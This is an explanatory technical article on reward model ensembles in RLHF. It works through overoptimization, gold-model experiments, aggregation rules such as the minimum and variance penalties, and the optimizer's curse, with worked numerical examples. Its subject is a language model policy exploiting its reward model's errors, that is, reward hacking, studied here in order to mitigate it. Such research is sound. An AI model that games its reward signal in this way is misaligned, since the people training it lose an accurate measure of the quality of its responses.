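# Mean, worst-case and variance-penalized scoring with reward model ensembles

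## Reward models, optimization pressure and how the damage is measured

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a language model's response and returns a score, which is higher for responses that people are more likely to prefer. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and the language model (the "policy") then learns to produce responses that score highly. The reward model stands in for people because asking them to judge every response would be too expensive.

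Reward models make errors, and a policy that searches for high scores will find the responses that its reward model overrates. Past some point the score keeps rising while the quality of the responses falls, which researchers call overoptimization. One defence is to train an ensemble of reward models for the same task and combine their scores into a single number with an aggregation rule. The simplest rule takes the average. More conservative rules take the lowest score, or subtract a penalty from the average when the members disagree. Whether the conservative rules help depends a good deal on how one measures the damage from overoptimization, and some of the usual measures can make these rules look better than they are.

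### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things by paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers y₂ to y₁ is then

P(y₂ preferred to y₁) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a predicted probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73% and a lead of 2 about 88%. To train on this formula, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, added a layer that outputs one number to a language model and minimized the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over their human comparisons. A comparison that the reward model gets right by 2 points has a loss of about 0.13, and one that it gets wrong by 2 points has a loss of about 2.13, so training mostly corrects confident mistakes. The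 reliability of the labels is also limited, since the researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of comparisons.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues point out in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that the added constant can even vary from prompt to prompt. This is a problem for ensembles, because the lowest of several scores is meaningless if each member has its own zero point. The paper's training objective therefore includes a small term that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. Other groups set the zero point by convention after training. Stiennon and colleagues put it at the average score of the human-written reference summaries, while *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, puts it at the average score of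 the labelers' own demonstrations.

### Two ways to apply pressure

The score that the optimizer maximizes, whether it comes from one reward model or from an ensemble, is the proxy reward. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy's weights alone. It draws n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. A larger n means more pressure, and the usual gauge of pressure is the KL distance, a measure of how far the distribution of returned responses has moved from the policy's original one:

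KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Suppose all possible responses are ranked by proxy reward and each is given a percentile u between 0 and 1. The percentile of one random draw is uniformly distributed, and that of the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). The KL distance between these distributions is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) over the best-of-n draws, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. Since the average of log u is −1/n, the KL distance is log n − (n − 1)/n.

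For n = 12,500 the natural logarithm is 9.43 and the second term is almost exactly 1, which leaves about 8.4 nats (the unit of KL distance under natural logarithms). Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, stopped at this n because sampling and scoring that many responses for 1,000 prompts took roughly 700 GPU hours. Each further nat needs about 2.7 times as many samples.

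Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound on the KL distance. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true KL distance cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69, but the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. At n = 12,500, this bound guarantees an error below 0.1 nats only if no response is likelier than about one in three billion. Paragraph-length answers will usually meet this condition, unlike one-word answers.

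Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm, and it does change the weights. In each round the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the policy slightly so that the high-scoring ones become likelier. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β·log[π(y|x) / π_init(y|x)],

where π is the policy in training, π_init is its starting point and β sets the strength. A response that has become 100 times likelier than it was at the start loses 4.6β. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the penalty is β times the KL distance. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for it: it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model saw in training.

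KL distances for best-of-n and PPO are not directly comparable. Best-of-n reaches about 8 to 10 nats in published experiments, while Coste and colleagues plot PPO runs out to 150. PPO does move further in KL for the same change in reward, but part of the difference probably comes from the estimator. For PPO, they average half the squared log ratio, because the plain average of the log ratio is noisy and can be negative. The squared version tracks the true KL distance only while the trained policy stays close to the initial one. If the log ratio were 10 on every response, the true distance would be 10, but the estimator would return 50.

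### The gold-model method

Stiennon and colleagues had already seen overoptimization with human judges. They trained policies at a range of KL penalties and asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. Measuring this effect precisely takes far more human labels than most groups can afford.

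In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (October 2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided the cost of human judgments by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, in place of humans. The gold model scored pairs of responses from the policy, and the higher-scoring response was always labeled as preferred. They generated 100,000 of these comparisons, held out a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against a proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and recorded both the proxy reward and the gold reward as the KL distance grew. Before plotting, they shifted each reward model's scores so that the initial policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to unit variance.

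The riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" illustrates the failure in their experiments. Best-of-10 against a 12-million-parameter proxy returned "A sponge", which scored 0.23 with the proxy and 0.48 with the gold model. Best-of-100 returned a muddled sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 with the proxy and −0.34 with the gold model. At n = 30,000 the winner was a sentence about a pothole. The gold model gave it 0.55, higher than its score for the sponge answer, so the gold model is fallible too. The method measures the distance between a small reward model and a large one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it does not measure how the large model differs from actual people.

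Averaged over many prompts the curves are smooth. With d for the square root of the KL distance, the fits are

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − β·d)
reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β·log d)

Here R is the gold reward, and α and β are fitted constants that differ between the two methods (this β is not the penalty strength above). The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β with a height of α²/4β. It returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL distance is four times its value at the peak. Beyond that, the optimized policy is worse than the initial policy. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a height of β times that d. Its slope at the origin is infinite, which cannot be right, and Gao and colleagues note that the form probably fails there.

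The best-of-n curve, chosen using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Larger proxies had a smaller β and so a later, higher peak. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

Gao and colleagues' explanation of the two constants bears on ensembles. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, and if the noise has the same variance as the gold reward, on average half of any gain in proxy score comes from noise. This noise slows the rise in gold reward but does not make it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute falls mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the learned link between features and quality no longer holds. For example, a reward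 model that learned from short answers that longer is better will keep rewarding length after it stops improving the answers.

In their runs, the KL penalty slowed the policy's movement away from the initial policy but did not change the gold reward at any given KL distance, so it had the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters.

Later work has mostly kept the shape of these curves but questioned the details. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train no separate reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold reward. The best-of-n form, which is quadratic in d, fits those data about as well, so they do not distinguish between the two. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias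 (2026) repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They tuned n for each proxy and found that the best attainable gold gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For their smallest proxies, a plain logarithm fits nearly as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the safer conclusion is that returns to data diminish very quickly. Because more labels improve robustness only slowly, getting more out of existing labels is more appealing.

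### Why train several reward models

Two reward models can do equally well on held-out comparisons and still fail on different responses. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task and size, varying only the random seeds, and the models' accuracies on ordinary validation data had a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. But the models disagreed under optimization. Two models with different pretraining seeds ranked different responses first among the same 16 candidates more than half the time, on both dialogue and summarization.

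Coste and colleagues tested five reward models that differed only in the fine-tuning seed. Some led to overoptimization and some did not, and validation loss did not predict which. The model with the highest loss did not lead to overoptimization, while others with lower losses did. A developer therefore cannot train five reward models and rely on validation loss to pick the best one.

The developer can use disagreement between the ensemble's members to reduce the effect of their errors. If one member overrates a bad response and four do not, averaging dilutes the error and a conservative rule may remove it. This works only to the extent that the members' errors differ. If all the members make the same error on a response, they don't disagree, and no rule based only on their scores can detect the error.

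### Three measures and their faults

Experiments with a gold model give two curves, average proxy reward and average gold reward, both against KL distance. Three numbers summarize the damage:

- the proxy-gold gap, which is the proxy reward minus the gold reward at a given point;
- the fall from the peak, which is the highest gold reward reached so far minus the current gold reward;
- the final gold reward, at the largest n or the last training step.

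Gao and colleagues read the gap as the shortfall between predicted and actual reward, and as a sign of how far the policy has exploited the proxy. The gap alone is misleading because it can change without any change in the policy's behavior. If a policy has a proxy reward of 1.6 and a gold reward of 0.9, the gap is 0.7. Subtracting 0.5 from every proxy score reduces the gap to 0.2 but leaves the gold reward at 0.9. Best-of-n still picks the same responses because their ranking is unchanged, and under PPO the best policy is still the best because every policy's expected score drops by the same 0.5.

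Conservative rules lower the proxy score by design, which can narrow the gap between proxy and gold scores without improving the policy. If the members of an ensemble disagreed equally about every response, a penalty for disagreement would subtract the same constant from every score, and the gap would narrow with no change in the policy. Shifting each proxy so that the initial policy averages 0 removes this constant. It does not remove differences of scale, such as halving every score, which also leaves best-of-n choices unchanged. Gao and colleagues therefore also rescaled their proxies against the gold model's graded preferences. Shifting also doesn't help when disagreement grows as the policy moves away from its start, because the penalty then lowers the proxy curve more and more, and the gap shrinks whether or not the responses improve.

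The fall from the peak uses only gold scores, so shifting the proxy's zero point does not affect it. However, a policy that improves very little can have no fall at all. For example, one policy's gold reward might rise from 0 to 1.0 and then drop to 0.8, while another's rises from 0 to 0.3 and stays there. The first has a fall of 0.2 and the second a fall of zero, even though the first ends with a much higher gold reward. A strong enough KL penalty will produce a policy like the second.

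Final gold reward comes closest to measuring what a developer wants, because outside a synthetic experiment nobody can see when gold reward peaks and stop there. But it depends on when the experiment ends. A rule that slows optimization may look poor at 3,000 PPO steps and good at 6,000. Coste and colleagues doubled the number of PPO steps for their largest reward models for roughly this reason.

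It also has no natural zero, and that matters as soon as someone reports a percentage. Here is one invented comparison on three versions of the same gold scale:

| Where the zero lies | Single reward model | Ensemble | Difference | Percentage gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy's average | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 50% |
| One unit lower | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 14% |
| 0.3 units higher | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 200% |

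The responses are identical in all three rows. With the zero at the initial policy, the percentage measures how much more the ensemble improved on the starting point than the single reward model did, but it still becomes very large when overoptimization has pushed the single reward model's score back towards zero. Reporting differences is safer. Aouad and colleagues report gains in gold score over the average at n = 1, in units of a fixed gold standard deviation, which sets both the zero and the unit.

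Win rate is the share of prompts on which one policy's response beats another's. It doesn't depend on the reward scale's zero or unit, but it doesn't measure the size of the difference. Win rate and percentage gain in reward can give quite different impressions of the same experiment. With noisy labels, Coste and colleagues report that ensembles improved gold reward by up to about 75% in best-of-n sampling. In the same setting, the ensembles' responses beat those chosen by single reward models on about 58% of prompts.

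## The aggregation rules and how they behave

Each common aggregation rule is a one-line formula, but the rules can rank the same responses in very different orders, and some have properties that few people would want in a reward.

### The formulas

Write r₁, …, r_k for the k members' scores for one response, μ for their average and σ² for their variance, (1/k)·Σ(r_i − μ)². The rules are:

- mean: μ
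- median: the middle score in order of size
- minimum: the lowest r_i
- lower confidence bound: μ − c·σ
- mean minus variance: μ − λ·σ²

The developer chooses the constants c and λ, and setting either to zero reduces its rule to the mean. Coste and colleagues use the mean, the minimum (worst-case optimization, or WCO) and the mean minus variance (uncertainty-weighted optimization, or UWO). Eisenstein and colleagues use the mean, the median, the minimum and the mean minus one standard deviation, which is the lower confidence bound with c = 1. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) presents the lower confidence bound with an adjustable constant.

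Averaging reduces the effect of one member's error but does not remove it, so Coste and colleagues do not count the mean as a conservative rule. If three of five members are accurate, the median stays within the range of their scores, however wrong the other two are. The minimum has no constant to tune, and Coste and colleagues argue that it prevents overoptimization as long as at least one member does not overestimate the true reward.

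That argument is slightly too strong. If the condition holds for every response, the lowest score never exceeds the true reward, so a response with a high lowest score must also have a high true reward. But the true reward can still fall during optimization. Suppose one response has a true reward of 3 and a lowest score of 1, and another has a true reward of 2 and a lowest score of 1.5. A policy that moves from the first to the second raises its lowest score by 0.5 while its true reward falls by 1.

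Some papers, including *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), divide by k − 1 instead of k when computing the variance. With five members this makes the variance 25% larger, so the paper's λ of 0.5 is equivalent to 0.625 under the formula above. The estimate is rough with either divisor, and for five normally distributed scores Hahami and colleagues put the relative error of the variance at about 71%.

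### What "uncertainty-weighted" means

UWO gives every ensemble member the same weight in the mean μ, then subtracts a penalty for disagreement, which is λ times the variance across members. The "weight" in the name refers to λ, not to extra weight for more reliable members. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes this variance as the predominant measure of uncertainty for reward models.

Coste and colleagues trace the rule to offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded data and cannot try out new actions. Two of the works they cite handle uncertainty in different ways. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, trained an ensemble of models to predict how an environment responds to actions, then trained a policy inside the predicted environment with the reward

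r(s, a) − λ·u(s, a),

where s is the state, a the action and u an estimate of the prediction error. If u really is an upper bound on the error, and λ is set as their theory requires, the penalized return never exceeds the true return, and the policy is maximizing a guaranteed floor. Yu and colleagues had no way to compute such a bound. In practice each of their models predicts a spread as well as an average, and u is the largest standard deviation that any one model predicts. They left λ to the user and advised raising it where u underestimates the error. So the direct ancestor of UWO subtracts a standard deviation, not a variance, and it does not measure disagreement between the members' average predictions.

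*Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) multiplies the training loss by β/Var, where β is a constant and Var is the variance of the estimated value over repeated passes through a network with random units switched off. Uncertain examples therefore have less effect on training. Wu and colleagues proposed this partly as an alternative to penalties, because treating everything unfamiliar as bad can make a policy needlessly conservative. UWO takes part of its name from this method but uses the kind of penalty they criticized, so "weighted" describes their method better than it describes UWO.

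Some ensembles weight their members. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) gives more weight to members that are more confident about an input. It measures confidence as the KL divergence between a member's internal representation of the input and a fixed reference distribution. A member with no information about the input tends to return the reference distribution, so it gets little weight.

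### Three responses and five members

Suppose five members score three responses to the same prompt:

| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 6.9 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 0.7 |

The variances are 5.54 for A, 0.004 for B and 0.5 for C. The rules then give:

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
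|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.20 | 1.50 | 2.10 | A |
| Median | 1.10 | 1.50 | 2.40 | C |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 1.40 | 0.70 | B |
| Lower confidence bound, c = 1 | −0.15 | 1.44 | 1.39 | B |
| Mean minus variance, λ = 0.5 | −0.57 | 1.50 | 1.85 | C |

Only the mean ranks A first, and it does so because of one score. If that score is an error, A is the worst of the three, worth about 1.0.

Whether B or C is the better choice depends on whether member 5, the only one that scores C low, is right. If member 5 is wrong, C is worth about 2.45, the average of the other four scores, and the minimum and the lower confidence bound lose almost a full point by selecting B. If C has a real flaw that only member 5 detected, C is worth 0.7 and B is the right choice. Since B is worth 1.5, C has the higher expected value unless member 5 has more than a 54% chance of being right. That probability can't be determined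 from the five scores, so choosing a rule amounts to guessing about it.

There is some reason to distrust A's high score more than C's low one. Because the optimizer searches for high scores, it tends to find responses that one member overrates, not responses that one member underrates. The minimum only partly reflects this asymmetry, since it is unaffected by a single high score but determined entirely by a single low one. The two penalties apply equally to high and low outliers, because a deviation in either direction adds to the variance.

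Mean minus variance and the lower confidence bound give different results for C because the variance penalty λσ² equals c·σ with an effective c of λσ. At λ = 0.5, this effective c is 0.35 for C and 1.18 for A. Mean minus variance therefore penalizes moderate disagreement less than the lower confidence bound does, and large disagreement more. With the bound's fixed c, the two penalties are equal at σ = c/λ, which is 2 for the constants used here.

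### When a higher score counts against a response

If member j raises its score by a small amount, the mean rises by 1/k of that amount and the variance changes by (2/k)(r_j − μ) times it. The combined effect on mean minus variance, per unit of increase, is

(1/k)·[1 − 2λ(r_j − μ)].

This is negative once r_j exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2λ). At λ = 0.5 the threshold is 1 point, and member 5's score for A is 4.7 points above the mean. If member 5 had given A 2.3 instead of 6.9, A's total would have risen from −0.57 to 1.14. No other score from member 5 would have given A a higher total.

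Variance-penalized scoring can lower the combined score when one member's score rises, whereas the mean, median and minimum never fall in that case. A developer may welcome the drop, since a score far above all the others is probably an error. But the penalty also applies when a member correctly gives an unusually good response a high score, and it grows with the size of that score.

For the lower confidence bound, the same calculation gives (1/k)·[1 − c(r_j − μ)/σ]. The threshold is σ/c above the mean, so its distance from the mean grows with the spread of the scores.

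### Totals below the lowest score

At λ = 0.5 the total for A is −0.57, although no member gave it less than 0.8. A response D that all five members score at −0.5 has zero variance, so its total is −0.5. D therefore ranks above A, even though every member scores A at least 1.3 points higher. This reversal cannot happen under the mean, the median or the minimum.

How far the lower confidence bound can fall depends on how far the lowest score can lie below the mean, a distance we call a. The other k − 1 deviations must add up to +a, and the sum of their squares is smallest, at a²/(k − 1), when they are all equal. Adding a² for the lowest score and dividing by k shows that the variance σ² is at least a²/(k − 1), so a is at most σ√(k − 1).

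For the opposite limit, measure every score from the lowest one. These distances are never negative and their average is a, so their squares add up to at most (ka)², which happens when only one of them is above zero. That makes the variance at most (k − 1)a². Together,

σ/√(k − 1) ≤ a ≤ σ√(k − 1).

With five members, the lowest score is always between 0.5 and 2 standard deviations below the mean. The lower confidence bound is therefore never below the minimum for c up to 0.5, and never above it for c of 2 or more. For values of c in between, the result depends on how the scores are spread. In A, a single high score produced the spread, and the lowest score is only 0.59 standard deviations below the mean, so the bound at c = 1 is below every member's score. In C, a single low score produced the spread, and it is 1.98 standard deviations below the mean, so the bound at c = 1 is well above the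 minimum.

The limits widen as the ensemble grows, to one third and 3 with ten members. If a paper uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by k − 1, the limits for five members are about 0.45 and 1.79.

Small values of c also prevent the other oddity, in which raising one score lowers the total. By the same argument, no single score can be more than two standard deviations above the mean of five, so this can't happen when c is at most 0.5. No λ gives the same guarantee, because the effective c is λσ and σ has no upper limit. A's total falls below its lowest score once λ passes 0.25, but C's does so only at 2.8.

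Hahami and colleagues, who connect the rules through a soft minimum, illustrate the problem with ten members, eight of which give a suspect response high scores and two of which give it low scores. With a large enough penalty, mean minus variance falls below both low scores. They object that no beliefs about which members are right could justify such a value, because any weighted average of the scores lies between the lowest and the highest. The objection is sound if one of the members must be right. If all of them may have overrated the response, a value below the lowest score could be reasonable, but disagreement is an odd basis for it, because an error that all members share produces no disagreement.

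The minimum also depends on the size of the ensemble. If the scores for a response came from a normal distribution, the lowest of five would be on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten would be 1.54 below. Adding members therefore lowers the minimum on average, even when the new members are as good as the old ones. The penalty rules change much less, because σ approaches a fixed value as the ensemble grows.

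### Changing the scale of the scores

Multiplying all the members' scores by s multiplies the mean and the standard deviation by s but the variance by s². The lower confidence bound becomes s(μ − cσ), so the rankings don't change. Mean minus variance becomes s(μ − λsσ²), which gives the same ranking as a penalty weight of λs on the old scale. To keep the old ranking, the developer must divide λ by s.

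Tripling every score in the example changes the winner under the variance penalty. At λ = 0.5, C's total is now 6.3 − 2.25 = 4.05 and B's is 4.5 − 0.02 = 4.48, so B replaces C. Under the lower confidence bound, B is ahead of C both before tripling (1.44 to 1.39) and after (4.31 to 4.18).

A published value of λ is therefore of little use without the scale of the rewards it was tuned on. Coste and colleagues found that 0.5 worked best in their best-of-n experiments, but a developer whose reward model scores are spread three times as widely would need about 0.17 to get the same behavior. Preference training sets a scale because the Bradley-Terry formula ties each difference in score to a probability, but that scale depends on how consistent the labels are and how long training lasts. Many groups also rescale the scores afterwards.

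Leaving c unadjusted works only if every member's scores change by the same factor. If one member's scores are spread twice as widely as the others', that member has twice the influence on the ranking under the mean and tends to dominate the variance. In PPO, the KL penalty subtracts an amount that doesn't scale with the scores, so under every rule its strength must also be multiplied by s.

### A separate zero point for every prompt

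All of these comparisons assume that a score of 1.5 means the same thing from every member. Preference training doesn't ensure this, because it allows all of member i's scores for prompt x to be shifted by a constant C_i(x), which can differ between members.

Under the mean the constants are harmless. The average becomes μ plus the average of the C_i(x), which is the same for every response to that prompt, so the ranking stays as it was. The variance becomes

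σ² + 2·cov(r_i, C_i) + var(C_i),

where both the covariance and the last term run over the members. The last term is the same for every response, but the covariance depends on the members' scores for the response in question, so it can change the ranking. The lower confidence bound has the same problem, because it takes the square root of this expression. The minimum can change because a constant can alter which member has the lowest score.

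In the example, suppose member 5 adds a constant to its scores for this prompt. It still ranks A above B and B above C, by the same margins. The winners and their totals are:

| Constant added by member 5 | Mean | Minimum | Lower confidence bound, c = 1 | Mean minus variance, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | A (1.80) | A (0.80) | B (0.30) | B (0.78) |
| 0 | A (2.20) | B (1.40) | B (1.44) | C (1.85) |
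| +2 | A (2.60) | C (2.30) | C (2.36) | C (2.49) |

The minimum can return any of the three responses, depending on the constant added to member 5's scores, which the training data do not determine. If the constant is negative and large enough, member 5 always has the lowest score and its ranking becomes the ensemble's ranking, while a large positive constant removes its influence. The median returns C in all three rows, but constants can change its choice too. If members 1 and 2 add large positive constants and members 3 and 4 add large negative ones, member 5 always supplies the middle score and A wins.

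Mean minus variance can also go wrong when the members' scores differ only by a constant. Suppose all five members would score a response alike, but one has a constant of more than 1.25 added to its scores. That member is then more than 1 point above the mean. At λ = 0.5, any further increase in its score lowers the total, so the ensemble penalizes what that member has learned to prefer.

Shifting each member so that its average score over many prompts is zero removes only one constant per member, not one per prompt. The sum-to-zero term that Eisenstein and colleagues add during training acts on each prompt separately. With it, the objective to be maximized is

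E[log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))] − η·E[(r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²],

where σ(·) is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model (not the standard deviation), y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the rejected one and η is 0.01. The paper prints a plus sign before the second term, which must be a slip, because in a maximized objective it would push the sums away from zero.

Adding C to both scores leaves the first term unchanged and turns the sum S into S + 2C, so the penalty is smallest when C = −S/2. For example, scores of 5 and 3 for a pair give a penalty of 0.01 × 64 = 0.64, while scores of 1 and −1 predict the same preference and give a penalty of zero. If the members train on the same pairs, the penalty pulls them all toward the same zero point, the midpoint of each pair's scores.

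The fix is approximate because it acts directly only on training prompts and has to generalize to new ones. It also conflicts slightly with the data when a prompt has more than two responses. If three responses appear in all three possible pairs, the two scores in every pair can sum to zero only if all three scores are zero. A small η keeps that distortion small. Coste and colleagues trained with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which does not determine the constants. Their ensemble members share a pretrained network and training data, which may keep the constants close together. Close agreement would be less likely among members with different pretraining seeds.

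Another approach removes the constants at scoring time. In best-of-n sampling, a developer can subtract each member's average score over the n candidates for a prompt from that member's scores, which cancels C_i(x) exactly. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) does something similar for policies trained directly on comparisons, where each member's reward is computed from the ratio of its policy's probabilities to a reference policy's. Before taking the minimum, the method subtracts from each member's reward a term based on that member's scores for other responses to the same prompt, using data the member was not trained on.

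Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary is factually consistent with its source, have no free constant, so Eisenstein and colleagues combine their factuality models without adjustment.

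## What theory says each rule assumes

Each aggregation rule rests on an assumption about the ensemble members' errors, and these assumptions can be stated exactly. Theory also gives bounds on how much true reward a developer loses, though some are too loose to be useful in practice.

### The optimizer's curse

Even when every option's score is unbiased, the highest score tends to overestimate its option's true value. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed this for decisions in general in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose each option's estimate equals its true value plus noise that averages zero. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, which on average equals the best option's true value. That value is at least as high as the chosen option's true value. So the chosen option's estimate is on average at least as high as its true value, and strictly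 higher whenever noise can affect the choice.

If three options are equally good and the noise in their estimates has a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is 0.85 too high on average. If the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the highest estimate is still 0.54 too high on average, although it belongs to the best option 73% of the time. The original paper gave 0.22 for that case because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.

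Their remedy is to replace each estimate with its Bayesian posterior mean, the expected true value given the estimate and a prior belief about how true values are distributed. If the prior and the noise model are both correct, the average disappointment is zero, because the posterior mean already accounts for all the scores and choosing an option based on them adds no new information. For the same reason, no rule using the same scores can have a higher expected true value than picking the highest posterior mean. Adding a penalty for uncertainty therefore can't increase the expected true value of the chosen option.

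For normally distributed values and errors the posterior mean has a simple form. Write m for the average true reward of the policy's responses, τ² for the variance of their true rewards, μ for the ensemble mean and v for the variance of its error. Then

posterior mean = m + (μ − m)·τ²/(τ² + v).

The score shrinks towards m, and more so when v is large. When v equals τ², a response keeps half its lead over the average, as in Gao and colleagues' account of noise as large as the signal.

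If v is the same for every response, shrinkage doesn't change the ranking, so best-of-n picks the same response and only the forecast of its quality improves. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, concludes that the best correction depends on whether the decision-maker wants an accurate estimate or low regret (the value lost by not choosing the best option).

Rankings change only when the error variance v differs between responses. With a prior mean m = 0 and prior variance τ² = 1, a response with a score of 2.0 and an error variance of 1 has a posterior mean of 1.0. A response with a score of 1.4 and an error variance of 0.25 has a posterior mean of 1.12, so it ranks higher despite its lower score.

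When v is small compared with τ², the formula is approximately

μ − (μ − m)·v/τ².

This is a variance penalty, but its weight grows with the response's lead over the average. To express it as a λ, one needs v in terms of the disagreement σ². If the members' errors are independent and equally large, v is on average σ²/(k − 1), so

λ = (μ − m)/((k − 1)·τ²).

With five members and τ² = 1, the familiar λ of 0.5 is correct for a response 2 points above average. It is twice the correct value for a response 1 point above average and half the correct value at 4 points. Stronger optimization finds higher-scoring responses, so a λ tuned under light optimization will be too small under heavy optimization. For responses below average, the correct λ is negative, so disagreement should raise the score.

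For responses A, B and C from the earlier example (one very high outlier, close agreement, one very low outlier), the posterior means with m = 0 and τ² = 1 are 0.92, 1.50 and 1.87. The ranking is the same as under mean minus variance at λ = 0.5, but A scores 0.92 instead of −0.57. Exact shrinkage never moves a score past the prior average, whereas its first-order approximation can move it past that average and has no lower limit as the variance grows.

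All of this depends on the prior. If a developer sets τ² too large, the scores shrink too little and some of the curse remains. Hierarchical Bayesian models, which *The optimizer's curse* (2026) attributes to Smith and Winkler, estimate the prior from the options themselves, but the difficulty remains. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025), Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues warn that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the choice of prior, and arguably more so under selection.

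The mean of an ensemble is not a posterior mean. For a response unlike anything in the training data, a correct posterior would fall back towards the prior mean m. Neural networks that learned "longer is better" have no such tendency and may all keep raising the score as responses get longer. The best theoretical case for a penalty is therefore that it makes up for the shrinkage missing from the members' scores.

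### The minimum as a lower bound

The argument for the minimum needs no prior. Write r*(y) for the true reward of response y and L(y) for its lowest member score. Suppose that for every response at least one member does not overrate it, so that L(y) ≤ r*(y). Let ŷ be the response with the highest L, and y* the response with the highest true reward. Then

r*(ŷ) ≥ L(ŷ) ≥ L(y*) = r*(y*) − [r*(y*) − L(y*)].

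The first step holds by assumption, and the second holds because ŷ has the highest L. So scoring by the minimum loses at most r*(y*) − L(y*), the amount by which it underrates the best response. In the earlier example, the best response had a true reward of 3 and a lowest score of 1, so the bound is 2. The rule selected a response with a true reward of 2, so the actual loss was 1.

The same proof works for a policy under a KL penalty. The penalty appears on both sides, and the loss in the penalized objective is at most the average underestimate over the best policy's responses.

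The minimum rule is attractive because its bound leaves out some errors that matter under the mean rule. With the mean, the loss can be as large as the overestimate of the selected response plus the underestimate of the best one, so a single badly overrated response anywhere in the search can cause a large loss. With the minimum, four of five members can overrate a bad response by any amount without affecting the bound, provided the fifth does not overrate it.

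The assumption is hard to meet, though. If the members' errors are independent and each is as likely to be positive as negative, all five overrate a given response with probability 1/32. Among 12,500 candidates, that is about 390 responses. With ten members the expected number is about 12, and it falls below one only with 14 or more. The assumption has to hold only at ŷ for the proof to work, so most of the 390 don't matter, but choosing the response with the highest minimum score favours responses that every member overrates. Errors that the members share make this worse.

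The minimum also has a cost when nothing is wrong with the ensemble. Suppose each member's score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, and measure everything in units of the noise's standard deviation:

| Members | Average distance of the minimum below the true reward | Standard deviation of the minimum | Standard deviation of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
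| 5 | 1.16 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.59 | 0.32 |

The 0.85 in the first row is the optimizer's curse with the sign reversed, since the lowest of three draws is on average as far below zero as the highest is above it.

If every response has the same amount of noise, taking the minimum lowers each score by the same amount on average. The minimum then doesn't systematically change the ranking, but it is noisier than the mean. The minimum of five members has about the same variance as the average of two, and the minimum of ten about the same as the average of three. Under strong selection, the minimum's disadvantage is somewhat smaller than these variances imply, because its larger errors tend to be downward, and responses scored too low are rarely selected.

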